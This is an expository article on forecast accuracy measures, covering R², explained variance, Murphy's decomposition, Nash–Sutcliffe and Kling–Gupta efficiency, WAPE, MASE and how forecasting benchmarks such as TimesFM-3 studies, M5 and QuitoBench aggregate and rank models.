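| 4 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.012 |

Over 50 steps, most random walks wander up or down, and least squares fits one walk's wandering to another's. The fit has no value for forecasting because the walks' next steps are independent of each other. Adjusted R² doesn't fix the problem because it treats the 50 values as independent observations, when each value mostly repeats the one before.

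Published regressions can also have a high R² in levels and an R² near zero in changes. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that doesn't depend on income). Its corrected R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes. In Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, a regression of attendance at American League baseball games on GDP per person has an R² of 0.939 in levels and 0.005 in changes.

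Collecting more data doesn't help. Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that as the series get longer, the R² of such a regression does not converge to zero and the test statistics grow without limit (Giles, 2015). The same is true of a straight line fitted against time. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a random walk with no trend gives an R² of around 0.44 at any sample length.

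Such a line can forecast poorly when extended into the future. For a random walk of 50 values with steps of variance 1, the fitted line's forecast of the next value has an expected squared error of about 7.3, compared with 1 for the naive forecast. The line is usually some distance from the last value, and a random walk has no tendency to return to the line. Fifty steps ahead, the line's expected squared error is still about two and a half times that of the naive forecast.

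Stock and Watson fitted one straight trend to the logarithm of American output per person in the 1950s and another to the 1960s, and extended both to the 1980s. The two forecasts for 1987 were not close to each other or to actual output, which also fell outside both uncertainty bands.

Granger and Newbold suggest fitting a model to both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, though they don't think this solves every case. They also recommend checking whether the residuals are correlated from one period to the next. If they are strongly correlated, the model is wrong, however high its R².

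## Explained variance and squared correlation

Using a naive forecast as the reference changes the denominator of R². Explained variance keeps the usual denominator and changes the numerator, replacing the average squared error with the variance of the errors:

explained variance = 1 − Var(y − f) / Var(y)

The variance measures how far the errors fall from their own average, so an error that is the same every week adds nothing to it. The MSE equals the variance of the errors plus the squared bias, and therefore

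R² = explained variance − bias² / Var(y).

The two scores agree only when the bias is zero. Otherwise explained variance is higher. The shop's six weekly sales figures have a variance of 16.67, which gives these scores:

| Forecast | Bias | Explained variance | Squared bias / variance of sales | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: always 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.84 | −3.84 |
| C: actual plus 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

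C gets a perfect score even though it is wrong every week, and it would still get one if it were 3,000 cases too high. A and B both score 0, as would a constant forecast of a million cases, because the errors of any constant forecast vary exactly as much as sales do.

The same thing happens in the earlier example from Baygin and colleagues. The forecasts that are always 15 too high have an R² of −5.14 and an MAE of 15, but their correlation with the actual values is 1.00 and their explained variance is 1. Always forecasting the mean gives an explained variance of 0 and an MAE of 5.24. A program that picked the highest explained variance would therefore choose the forecasts with the larger MAE.

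### The two functions in scikit-learn

The scikit-learn library computes explained variance with *explained_variance_score* and R² with *r2_score*. The documentation for *explained_variance_score* warns that models differing only in their intercepts get the same explained variance, and says that R² is usually preferable. The documentation for *r2_score* adds that the two scores are equal when the errors average zero.

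In one of the library's examples, the actual values are 1, 1 and −6 and the forecasts are 2, 2 and −5, so each forecast is too high by 1. Explained variance is 1.0 and R² is 0.908. The gap is small only because the actual values vary so much.

The names "R²" and "explained variance" are easy to confuse, because the scikit-learn user guide describes R² as the proportion of variance the model explains. The two scores are equal for a least squares line with an intercept, scored on the data used to fit it, because the errors then average zero. Errors on a test period rarely average zero, so the scores usually differ there, and a paper that reports "variance explained" needs to give the formula.

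Both functions also need a rule for actual values that never change, because the denominator is then zero. By default they return 1.0 for perfect forecasts and 0.0 for imperfect ones, so that an automatic search over model settings can continue. In the documentation's example, three perfect forecasts of −2 score 1.0, and changing one of them by a hundred-millionth lowers the score to 0.0. The explained variance formula can also give 0/0 for a wrong forecast, just as it does for a perfect one. This happens if a spare part never sells and the forecast is always 5, because the errors have no variance either.

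### Splitting R² into three parts

A forecast can follow the ups and downs of the actual values and still have a poor R², either because it is too high or low on average or because it swings too much or too little. Three quantities separate these faults:

- r is the correlation between the forecasts and the actual values. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line.
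- s is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the actual values.
- b is the bias divided by the standard deviation of the actual values.

The variance of a difference is

Var(y − f) = Var(y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(y, f),

where Cov(y, f), the covariance, equals r times the two standard deviations. Dividing by Var(y) turns the right-hand side into 1 + s² − 2rs. Subtracting this from 1 gives

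explained variance = 2rs − s² = r² − (r − s)².

R² also deducts the squared bias:

R² = r² − (r − s)² − b².

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1988. He called b² the unconditional bias and (r − s)² the conditional bias, because the second depends on the level of the forecast. When s is larger than r, high forecasts tend to be too high and low forecasts too low, and these errors can cancel in the average.

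Explained variance omits the b² term, and squared correlation omits (r − s)² as well. Squares can't be negative, so r² is always at least as high as explained variance, which is always at least as high as R². For Forecast C, r and s are both 1 and b² is 0.54, so only the offset keeps its R² below 1.

For a least squares line with an intercept, scored on the data used to fit it, b is zero, s equals r, and all three scores are equal. R² gets its name from this case. On new data, R² can be negative, so it need not be a square.

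### Squared correlation as a score

Suppose forecasts have a correlation of r = 0.9 with the actual values and a standard deviation s = 2 times as large. Squared correlation is 0.81, which looks good, but explained variance is 0.81 − (0.9 − 2)² = −0.40. If the forecasts are also unbiased, R² is −0.40 too. When weekly sales have a standard deviation of 10 cases, these unbiased forecasts have an RMSE of 11.8 cases, compared with 10 cases for always forecasting the mean.

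Squared correlation is the R² that the forecasts would have after the best possible straight-line correction. Here the correction multiplies each forecast's distance from the average forecast by r/s, or 0.45, and would cut the RMSE to 4.4 cases. But nobody can work out the exact correction until the test period is over. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) applies the decomposition to weather forecasts, with the historical climate as the reference, and concludes that squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill.

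The correction can hide serious faults. Forecasts with r = −0.9 and s = 1 tend to fall when sales rise, yet their squared correlation is again 0.81, while their explained variance is −2.8. If someone compared Forecast C in bottles with sales in cases, every forecast would be more than twelve times too high and explained variance would be −120, but the squared correlation would still be 1. Squared correlation also can't score the mean forecast that R² uses as its reference, because the correlation is undefined when the forecasts are constant.

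### Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and models tuned on squared error

Hydrologists use the R² formula to compare simulated and observed river flow, and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) after a 1970 paper. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) argue that interpreting its values requires a suitable baseline. In a river fed by melting snow, for example, the average flow for the whole year is an easy baseline to beat, because the flow rises every spring.

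*Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) uses the three-part split to show that tuning a model on this score favours simulated flows that vary less than the real ones. For a given correlation, the score is highest when s equals r, and r is below 1 for any imperfect model. Tuning on MSE has the same effect.

R² can also give bias very little weight. If a river's flow has a standard deviation twice its mean, a model that overstates the total volume of water by 20% has a b of magnitude 0.1, which lowers R² by only 0.01.

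As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues tried a score that measures the distance of all three components from their ideal values:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (s − 1)² + (m − 1)²)

Here m is the mean simulated flow divided by the mean observed flow, and KGE is the Kling–Gupta efficiency. They tuned six parameters of a rainfall-runoff model on five years of daily data from each of 49 Austrian river basins, once for NSE and once for KGE.

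Models tuned on NSE and on KGE had almost the same correlations. But s was within 10% of 1 in only 18% of the basins with the NSE models, and in all of them with the KGE models. The total flow was wrong by more than 10% in 16% of the basins with the NSE models and in none with the KGE models. Over three further years of data, the flows simulated by the NSE models still varied too little, while the KGE models kept a median s close to 1, with more scatter between basins.

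In a few basins, tuning on KGE improved all three components and lowered NSE. The Zaya River is one of them:

| | Tuned on NSE | Tuned on KGE | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, r | 0.714 | 0.733 | 1 |
| Ratio of standard deviations, s | 0.871 | 1.026 | 1 |
| Ratio of means, m | 1.019 | 1.001 | 1 |
| NSE | 0.484 | 0.452 | 1 |

NSE fell because s moved away from r on its way to 1.

Whether this is a fault of squared error depends on what the forecasts are for. A forecast of the mean should vary less than the actual values, because part of their variation is unpredictable. When s equals r and the bias is zero, the best-fitting line for the actual values given the forecasts has a slope of exactly 1, so high forecasts are not systematically too high. Stretching these forecasts until s reaches 1 makes them worse forecasts of the mean and, with r = 0.7, lowers R² from 0.49 to 0.40.

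A model tuned on NSE can suit ordinary forecasting but still reproduce floods poorly. When Gupta and colleagues regressed observed flow on simulated flow for such a model of the Pitten River, the slope was 0.96, which is nearly ideal for forecasting. The slope was only 0.77 when they regressed simulated flow on observed flow, and the model tended to underestimate peaks above 10 cubic metres per second. KGE reduces this problem but isn't a general replacement for R². It gives equal weight to three quantities that may matter unequally, and a KGE of zero doesn't correspond to forecasting the mean. The mean forecast has a KGE of about −0.41 if its undefined correlation is counted as zero.

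### Offsets that the forecaster can remove

Ignoring bias is reasonable if the forecaster can estimate the offset beforehand and subtract it. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is still useful to an owner who knows this. The shop could find Forecast C's offset from just one week of forecasts.

Real offsets take longer to estimate, because other errors obscure them. If the errors are independent and the offset is constant, estimating it from k earlier forecasts gives an expected R² of roughly

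explained variance − (1 − explained variance) / k.

With an explained variance of 0.8, the corrected forecasts would have an R² of about 0.78 if the correction were estimated from ten earlier forecasts, but only 0.70 if it were estimated from two.

The correction can also make a forecast worse if the offset changes. Suppose C was 3 cases too high in the past but is 3 cases too low throughout the test period. Subtracting 3 makes it 6 cases too low and reduces its R² from 0.46 to −1.16, while its explained variance stays at 1.

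Explained variance scores forecasts too favorably because it subtracts the average error of the test period, which nobody knows in advance. Even an unbiased forecast has some average error by chance, and the formula removes that too. In a six-week test with independent weekly errors, this removes a sixth of the expected squared error. It is safer to correct the forecasts' bias using earlier data and then report R² on the test period. The example of Murphy's score in the documentation for climpred, a package for evaluating climate forecasts, similarly removes the bias before computing the score.

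A forecast verification group at the World Meteorological Organization lists bias, association and accuracy as separate attributes of forecast quality. Reporting r, s and b next to R² keeps these attributes separate and shows whether a bad score comes from an easily fixed offset or from forecasts that miss the rises and falls.

### Value predictions in reinforcement learning

Explained variance is also a routine diagnostic in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Many of these programs train a value function, which predicts the total future reward (the return) from the current situation. Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, logs the explained variance of these predictions during training. The sample log in its *Logger* has a value of 0.999.

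A constant offset in the predictions often does little harm in this setting. The algorithms score each action by the return minus the predicted value. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, every score falls by that amount and the comparison between actions stays the same. The offset matters more when an algorithm also uses the predictions to estimate the returns, because it can then affect some steps more than others.

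However, the library's guide to interpreting the score is wrong in general. In it, 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means doing no better than predicting zero, and negative values mean doing worse than that. But a value function that is always 50 too high also scores 1. Suppose the returns average 100, with a standard deviation of 1. Predicting 100 every time and predicting 0 every time both score 0, but their average squared errors are 1 and 10,001. Unbiased predictions whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 score −3, although their average squared error is only 4, far lower than that of predicting 0.

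The same log includes the value loss, which is usually based on the error between predicted and estimated returns and can show an offset that explained variance misses. But when the return estimates include later value predictions, part of the offset can appear in both the predictions and the estimates and cancel out.

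## Pooled percentage errors and errors scaled by a naive forecast

MAPE has trouble with small actual values because it divides each error before averaging. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up all the absolute errors, adds up all the absolute actual values, and divides once:

WAPE = 100% × Σ |y − f| / Σ |y|

The shop sold 54 cases in its six weeks. Forecast A (always 9) and Forecast C (always 3 too high) each have absolute errors totaling 18, for a WAPE of 33.3%. Forecast B (always 1) has absolute errors totaling 48, for a WAPE of 88.9%. WAPE, which some forecasters call the MAD/mean ratio, is the MAE divided by the average absolute actual value, so on a single test period it ranks forecasts exactly as MAE does.

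WAPE is also the average of the weekly percentage errors, weighted by each week's sales. A's 800% error in the slow week gets a weight of only 1/54. The next table varies that week's sales.

| Sales in week 5 | MAPE of A | WAPE of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 147% | 33.3% |
| Half a case | 297% | 34.6% |
| One bottle | 1,797% | 35.6% |
| Nothing | infinite | 35.8% |

Pooling doesn't help when the actual values total zero, as they do for a spare part that nobody buys during the test. WAPE also needs a scale with a true zero, so it is no better suited to Celsius temperatures than MAPE.

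Always forecasting zero gives a WAPE of exactly 100%, because the total error equals the total of the actual values. This is a useful reference point, but a forecast that scores above 100% isn't necessarily useless. For the earlier spare part that sells 5 units on four days out of ten, forecasting the mean has an expected WAPE of 120%, so the zero forecast scores better, as it does under MAE.

### One total or an average over series

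With several series, an analyst can pool them into one WAPE or average the WAPEs of the individual series, and the results can differ a great deal. In the earlier chain, the small shop sells an average of 9 cases a week and the large outlet sells 900. One forecasting method has an MAE of 3 at the small shop and 310 at the large outlet, while another has MAEs of 8 and 300.

| Method | Small shop | Large outlet | Pooled WAPE | Average of the two |
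|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 33.3% | 34.4% | 34.4% | **33.9%** |
| Rival | 88.9% | 33.3% | **33.9%** | 61.1% |

The small shop makes up 1% of sales, so it has 1% of the weight in the pooled figure. The rival's terrible forecasts there therefore barely affect that figure, just as they barely affect the simple average of the two MAEs.

Pooling also requires quantities that can sensibly be added. If one product's sales are recorded in bottles and another's in cases, switching the first to cases of twelve cuts its weight by a factor of twelve. Kazemzadeh and Naderi make a related point when they treat total unit sales across different medicines as a commercial reporting convention.

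Averaging the separate WAPEs weights every series equally, but it brings back a milder form of MAPE's problem, because a product with very low sales can have an enormous WAPE. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring Forecasting Accuracy*, encountered this when testing whether managers' adjustments improved monthly forecasts for 412 household and personal care products. The managers had changed 4,779 of the 6,882 statistical forecasts by hand. With errors divided by each product's mean sales, the adjustments raised the average error from 0.36 to 0.37, so they appeared to do slight harm. After a 5% trim of the extreme values, the adjustments lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.31, so they appeared to help.

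### Dividing by past naive errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE in the test period by the average error that a naive forecast made on the earlier data:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

Here T is the number of earlier observations, and the sum covers those that have a value m periods before. The divisor uses the ordinary naive forecast when m = 1 and, for monthly data, the seasonal naive forecast when m = 12. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squared errors instead and takes the square root of the ratio.

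Suppose the shop's six weeks of sales are now the history. Sales changed by 2, 4, 6, 13 and 8 cases from week to week, an average of 6.6. Over the next three weeks the shop sells 11, 7 and 12 cases, and the forecast was 9 each time. The absolute errors are 2, 2 and 3, so the MAE is 2.33 and the MASE is 2.33/6.6, or 0.35. The MSE is 5.67 and the average squared change in the history is 57.8, so the RMSSE is the square root of 5.67/57.8, or 0.31.

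Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* and argued that scaled errors should become the standard. They tried four simple methods on three real series: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method, which adds a trend. MASE was the only measure in their tables usable on all three series. Zeros ruled out the percentage measures on two of them. The third, from the M3 competition, had some equal consecutive values, for which the naive forecast has an error of zero, so any measure that divides each error by the naive error for the same period would divide by zero. MASE averages the absolute naive errors before dividing, so it fails only if all the historical values are equal.

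The divisor uses only differences between values, so moving the zero point has no effect, and temperatures get the same MASE in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin. Because the divisor is also fixed before the test begins, the best forecast is still the median under MASE and the mean under RMSSE, without the distortion caused by dividing by the outcome.

The usual test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, which Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995, relies on certain properties of the mean and variance of the errors. Franses (2015) argues in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that MASE is compatible with this test, while several other measures aren't.

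Hyndman and Koehler explain that a MASE of 2 means the test errors were about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors in the past. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the naive forecast would have done better in the test, because forecasting further ahead is harder. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the expected absolute error grows with the square root of the horizon, so the best possible forecasts for the next 12 periods, which are the naive forecasts, have a MASE of about 2.4.

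### Small and noisy divisors

A flat history makes the MASE divisor zero. A nearly flat one is worse in practice, because the software still returns a number. Suppose a spare part sold one unit in 104 weeks. Sales changed twice, by one unit each time, so the divisor, the mean absolute weekly change, is 2/103, or 0.019. If the part sells one unit in a ten-week test and the forecast was always zero, the MASE is 5.2. The forecast was wrong only once, by one unit, but in an average over many products this part can outweigh several others with serious errors.

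The choice of m also changes the divisor. In the earlier example of quarterly sales that average 20, 60, 100 and 60 cases, the ordinary naive forecast misses by about 40 cases and the seasonal one by about 8. A method with an MAE of 6 has a MASE of 0.15 with the first divisor and 0.75 with the second. Both values are valid, so readers need to know the divisor, as they do with NRMSE.

A short history makes the divisor unreliable. With two years of monthly data and m = 12, it is calculated from only 12 differences. *Foundation or Formula?*, the September 2026 simulation study of Google's TimesFM-3, measured how much the divisor varies by generating the same kind of series 200 times. For one seasonal process, the divisor's standard deviation was 33% of its mean with 24 observations and 9% with 200 observations. For the other, it stayed between 34% and 44% at every length, so more data did not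 help. Comparisons between methods on the same series are affected much less, because all the methods share the divisor.

### Davydenko and Fildes's geometric mean

When the number of forecasts varies between series, the overall MASE is an average of the series' error ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. Davydenko and Fildes object to averaging the ratios arithmetically. Suppose a method has half the benchmark's MAE on one series and twice its MAE on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average is 1.25, so the benchmark looks better. If the two methods swap roles, the average is still 1.25, but the original benchmark now looks worse.

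They multiply the ratios instead of adding them:

AvgRelMAE = (Π rᵢ^nᵢ)^(1/Σnᵢ)

For series i, rᵢ is the method's MAE divided by the benchmark's MAE over the same test periods, and nᵢ is the number of forecasts. In the example, the result is √(0.5 × 2) = 1, whichever method is the benchmark. Changing the divisor, here the benchmark's MAE, doesn't affect the ranking, as with a geometric mean of NRMSEs.

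Davydenko and Fildes overstate slightly when they call the arithmetic average of MAE ratios biased in favour of the benchmark. If the benchmark has an MAE of 10 on each of two series and the method has 5 and 20, the method's total error is 25 against 20, or 1.25 times as much, and a company that pays for every unit of error is worse off using the method. The geometric mean is the better choice when doubling an error on one series should exactly offset halving it on another. The case for it is strongest when nobody can say what a unit of error costs on each series.

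In the data on managers' changes, the two averages mostly gave similar results. MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90 after the changes, and AvgRelMAE, with the statistical forecast as the benchmark, was also 0.90. The results differed for upward changes, where MASE was 0.97 before and after but AvgRelMAE showed a 4% improvement.

The geometric mean is also biased when each series has few forecasts, because it gives too little weight to occasional huge errors. In *Forecast Error Measures*, Davydenko and Fildes (2016) compare two methods whose errors have the same variance. The first method's errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so most are small and a few are huge, while the second's are normally distributed. With one forecast per series, the geometric mean of the ratios is about 0.69 in favour of the first method, although the ratio of their expected absolute errors is 0.80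 and their RMSEs are equal. Davydenko and Fildes consider the bias usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series.

### The TimesFM-3 simulation

TimesFM-3 is a pretrained model, so a test on published data may include series it saw in training. *Foundation or Formula?* avoids this by generating new series from nine known processes. Four belong to the ARIMA family, including one with drift and one with a 12-period season. One is an exponential smoothing process with a trend and a season. The other four produce a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out, intermittent demand, and noise that alternates between calm and turbulent spells.

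Each process produced 200 series at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Every method forecast the next 12 values of each series. The researchers wrote down the processes, methods and measures before making any forecast. The classical methods received the history and the true seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the history.

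| Method | Scenarios with the lowest average MASE | Worst ratio to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 10 | 2.22 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 5.65 |
| Average of the ARIMA, smoothing and Theta forecasts | 2 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 2 | 4.69 |

The last column shows the largest of each method's 36 ratios, where each ratio is the method's average MASE divided by the lowest average MASE in the same scenario. TimesFM-3 was often not the best method, but its MASE was never far above the lowest. With at least four seasonal cycles of history, automatic ARIMA's MASE was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process. With only two cycles, the automatic methods almost never chose a seasonal model, and automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03 on data from an exponential smoothing process, compared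 with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast.

The ratios in the last column depend on which methods are compared. In a later version of the experiment, which drew the parameters of each process at random, automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 2.12. This fell to 1.58 when the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of being told the period, although ARIMA's error in the scenario where the ratio had been 2.12 did not change. The ratio fell only because the best method in that scenario, the seasonal naive forecast, became less accurate without the known period, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26.

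### An all-zero forecast with the lowest MASE

On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose method, and it also beat six methods designed for such data. These results looked impressive until the researchers added two trivial forecasts, zero and the historical mean. The ranges below cover the four history lengths. Bias is in the same scaled units as MASE and is positive when forecasts are too low.

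| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | **0.668–0.718** | 0.785–0.825 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, average of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Historical mean | 0.924–0.975 | **0.692–0.744** | 0.02 to 0.07 |

The zero forecast had the lowest MASE of any method at every length, and the historical mean did much better on RMSSE. Both results follow from the process itself. In each period there is a 30% chance of a sale, and the average sale is 5 units, so the mean is 1.5 and the median is 0. These are the expected errors before and after scaling:

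| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAE / naive MAE | RMSE / naive RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 1.50 | 2.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 (mean) | 2.11 | 2.54 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Naive | 2.30 | 3.59 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns are close to the simulated scores. Scaling removes the units but doesn't change whether the median or the mean scores better. WAPE doesn't help either, since it gives the zero forecast 100% and the mean forecast 140%.

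TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and uses the median as its point forecast. On this process the median is usually close to zero. Averaging the nine quantiles instead roughly estimates the mean, which gives the same model a much worse MASE, a better RMSSE and almost no bias. Its advantage on MASE therefore came from reporting the median, and a company that stocked parts by that forecast would keep running out.

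An independent process like this one suits the historical mean unusually well, because the recent past contains no extra information. A model might do better on real demand with streaks or seasons. The researchers also varied the chance of a sale between 10% and 60% and added outliers. In every version and at every length, the best of three methods for intermittent demand still had a lower RMSSE than TimesFM-3.

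### How 2026 benchmarks combine scores

Benchmarks of pretrained forecasting models need one overall score for many unrelated data sets. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure for TIME, their benchmark of 12 models on 98 forecasting tasks from 50 data sets. They average a model's MASE within each task, divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task, and take the geometric mean over the tasks. A score of 0.7 means the model's error is typically 30% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

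For one forecast of one series, the two MASEs have the same divisor, so their ratio is just the ratio of the two MAEs in the test period, as in AvgRelMAE. But for a task with many series, the MASEs are averaged before the second division, so a series with a tiny divisor can still dominate its task. The second division then only affects how tasks compare with each other, and because of the geometric mean it doesn't change the ranking of models.

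The ranking depends on whether the benchmark averages by task or by series. A data set with a thousand series counts the same as one with five if the benchmark averages by task, but two hundred times as much if it averages by series. Qiao and colleagues found that rankings by series, calculated for groups with features such as a strong trend, did not match the overall ranking by task. They attribute this to the level of averaging, but the groups also contain different series, so the comparison can't isolate that cause. They leave open which level is right. They also found that models often forecast a nearly flat line for highly variable series and can get competitive scores that way.

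One very bad score affects the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean, but one nearly perfect score affects it more.

| Ratio on the remaining task | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 1.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

With the ratio of 0.001, the model ranks above a rival that beats the seasonal naive forecast by 5% on every task, because the rival's geometric mean is 0.95. With 20 tasks instead of 98, the single near-perfect result would lower the overall score to 0.71. A ratio of exactly zero makes the overall score zero, regardless of the other tasks.

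Near-perfect scores are most likely on series that barely change. Qiao and colleagues make such scores less likely by flagging nearly constant series for review before adding them to the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes suggest replacing an MAE of zero with a small number such as 0.001, then trimming the most extreme series at both ends. If more than about 30% of the series have an MAE of zero, they suggest counting how often each method wins instead of averaging.

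A single data set can move the average most when the benchmark is small. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a language model better descriptions of relevant events for nine existing data sets, and its geometric-mean MASE fell from 0.906 to 0.840. Halving the error on one data set and leaving the other eight unchanged would produce the same fall. Their own benchmark has 190 series, and they report that model rankings are quite unstable with fewer than 20.

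## How often the choice of measure changes which forecast wins

The 1982 M-competition showed that the choice of accuracy measure can change the ranking of forecasting methods, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022). Forecasters still disagree about how much this matters.

In a 2020 commentary on the M4 competition, Kolassa argues from theory that the choice of measure changes which forecast wins, because each measure has its own optimal forecast, and that scoring one set of forecasts on several measures therefore makes little sense.

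*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) compared the average rankings of methods under the measures most common in research and business, in a large empirical study. The rankings differed only slightly, especially between measures of the same type (percentage, relative or scaled). Agreement within a type is weak evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter, because such measures often share most of their formula. R², MSE and RMSE, which Chicco and colleagues counted separately, are the extreme case of this overlap.

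The two positions are compatible. Kolassa's argument is about which number to report from a given predictive distribution. The empirical study compared methods that also differ in how well they predict, and those differences in skill can be much larger than the effect of reporting the wrong number.

### The cost of reporting the wrong number

Suppose two forecasters agree that next month's sales follow the same lognormal distribution, but one reports its mean and the other its median. The table shows how much each score increases when a forecaster reports the wrong number. As before, when σ is small, it is roughly the relative spread of the outcomes.

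| σ | MAE, reporting the mean instead of the median | RMSE, reporting the median instead of the mean | MAPE, reporting the mean instead of the MAPE optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 4.4% | 189% |

With σ = 0.2, a method that is 5% more accurate than its rival will normally come first on both MAE and RMSE, whether it reports the mean or the median. With σ = 1, a forecaster who reports the mean has a 12% higher MAE than an equally skilled rival who reports the median. For comparison, the M4 winner's SMAPE was 9.4% lower than the benchmark's. MAPE is far more sensitive to which number a forecaster reports, and can change the ranking at levels of uncertainty where MAE and RMSE still agree.

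### Disagreement caused by small samples

Two measures can also rank forecasts differently by chance. Armstrong and Collopy examined this by comparing each measure's rankings across subsamples of their 191 economic series. Percent Better, the share of forecasts that beat the naive forecast, was the most stable measure, with an average correlation of 0.70 between subsamples. RMSE was the least stable. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, its correlation was −0.13, so its ranking on one subsample did not help predict its ranking on another.

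They then compared the measures, first on 18 annual series and then on all 90. Two of the measures use the relative absolute error, which divides a method's absolute error by the naive forecast's absolute error for the same period. GMRAE is the geometric mean of these ratios and MdRAE is their median.

| Measures compared | Rank correlation, 18 series | Rank correlation, 90 series |
|---|---|---|
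| RMSE and MAPE | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| RMSE and GMRAE | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| RMSE and MdRAE | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| MAPE and GMRAE | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| MAPE and MdRAE | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.34 | 0.68 |

RMSE and MdRAE gave partly opposite rankings on 18 series but largely agreed on 90. Armstrong and Collopy reasoned that if the measures captured different things, more data would not make their rankings agree, and concluded that the measures assess the same underlying accuracy.

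That conclusion holds better for some measures than for others. Percent Better ignores the size of errors, and its average correlation with the other five measures was only 0.43 even with 90 series. The average correlation among those five was 0.80, although RMSE and MAPE remained well short of agreement. Armstrong and Collopy tested only economic and demographic data with a true zero, and said they did not know whether their results applied to other kinds. For choosing between methods, they recommended MdRAE for few series and the median absolute percentage error for many.

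A ranking based on many series can still be unreliable if a few of them dominate the score. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, studied a retail sales competition with 30,490 series at its most detailed level. The official measure was an RMSSE weighted by sales revenue, with equal weight given to each of 12 levels of aggregation. Total sales, a single series, therefore had a twelfth of the weight.

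They split the detailed series at random into two halves 76 times and ranked the same entries on each half. For the top five entries, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29. It rose to 1.00 for plain RMSSE when every series at every level had equal weight, but that weighting gave almost no influence to the totals that matter to a retailer's budget. Both halves covered the same dates, so a correlation of 1.00 doesn't mean the ranking would hold the following year.

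A ranking can be stable without being useful. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that ranking methods alphabetically would be perfectly stable. SMAPE was among the most stable measures in their test, but it can favour a forecast of zero on intermittent series, which were the focus of the M5.

### MAE and MSE in QuitoBench

In *QUITOBENCH*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 series of application traffic from Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. Each model forecast every series in 18 set-ups, with different lengths of history and forecast horizons. This gives 232,200 results, or 23,220 comparisons of the ten models. Xue and colleagues divided the series into eight groups of similar size by the strength of their trend and seasonality and by how predictable they were.

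The table shows each model's average rank over the eight groups, where 1 is best. "Trained" models learned from the benchmark's own training data, while pretrained models did not.

| Model | Type | Average rank by MAE | Average rank by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained | 2.88 | 2.57 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 3.35 | 4.84 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 4.19 | 4.99 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 4.33 | 5.43 |
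| PatchTST | Trained | 4.36 | 3.34 |
| iTransformer | Trained | 4.68 | 4.07 |
| TSMixer | Trained | 5.51 | 4.56 |
| DLinear | Trained | 7.27 | 6.59 |
| Exponential smoothing | Statistical | 9.18 | 8.99 |
| Seasonal naive | Statistical | 9.25 | 9.63 |

When MSE replaces MAE in Xue and colleagues' comparison of ten models, all three pretrained models fall three places, and PatchTST, iTransformer and TSMixer each rise three. Xue and colleagues nevertheless describe their metrics as showing "remarkable consistency". CrossFormer comes first on both measures, and the same three models come last. The rank correlation is 0.67 for all ten models but −0.54 for the six in the middle. Adding weak baselines to a comparison can therefore make two measures appear to agree, even if they give different winners in every close comparison.

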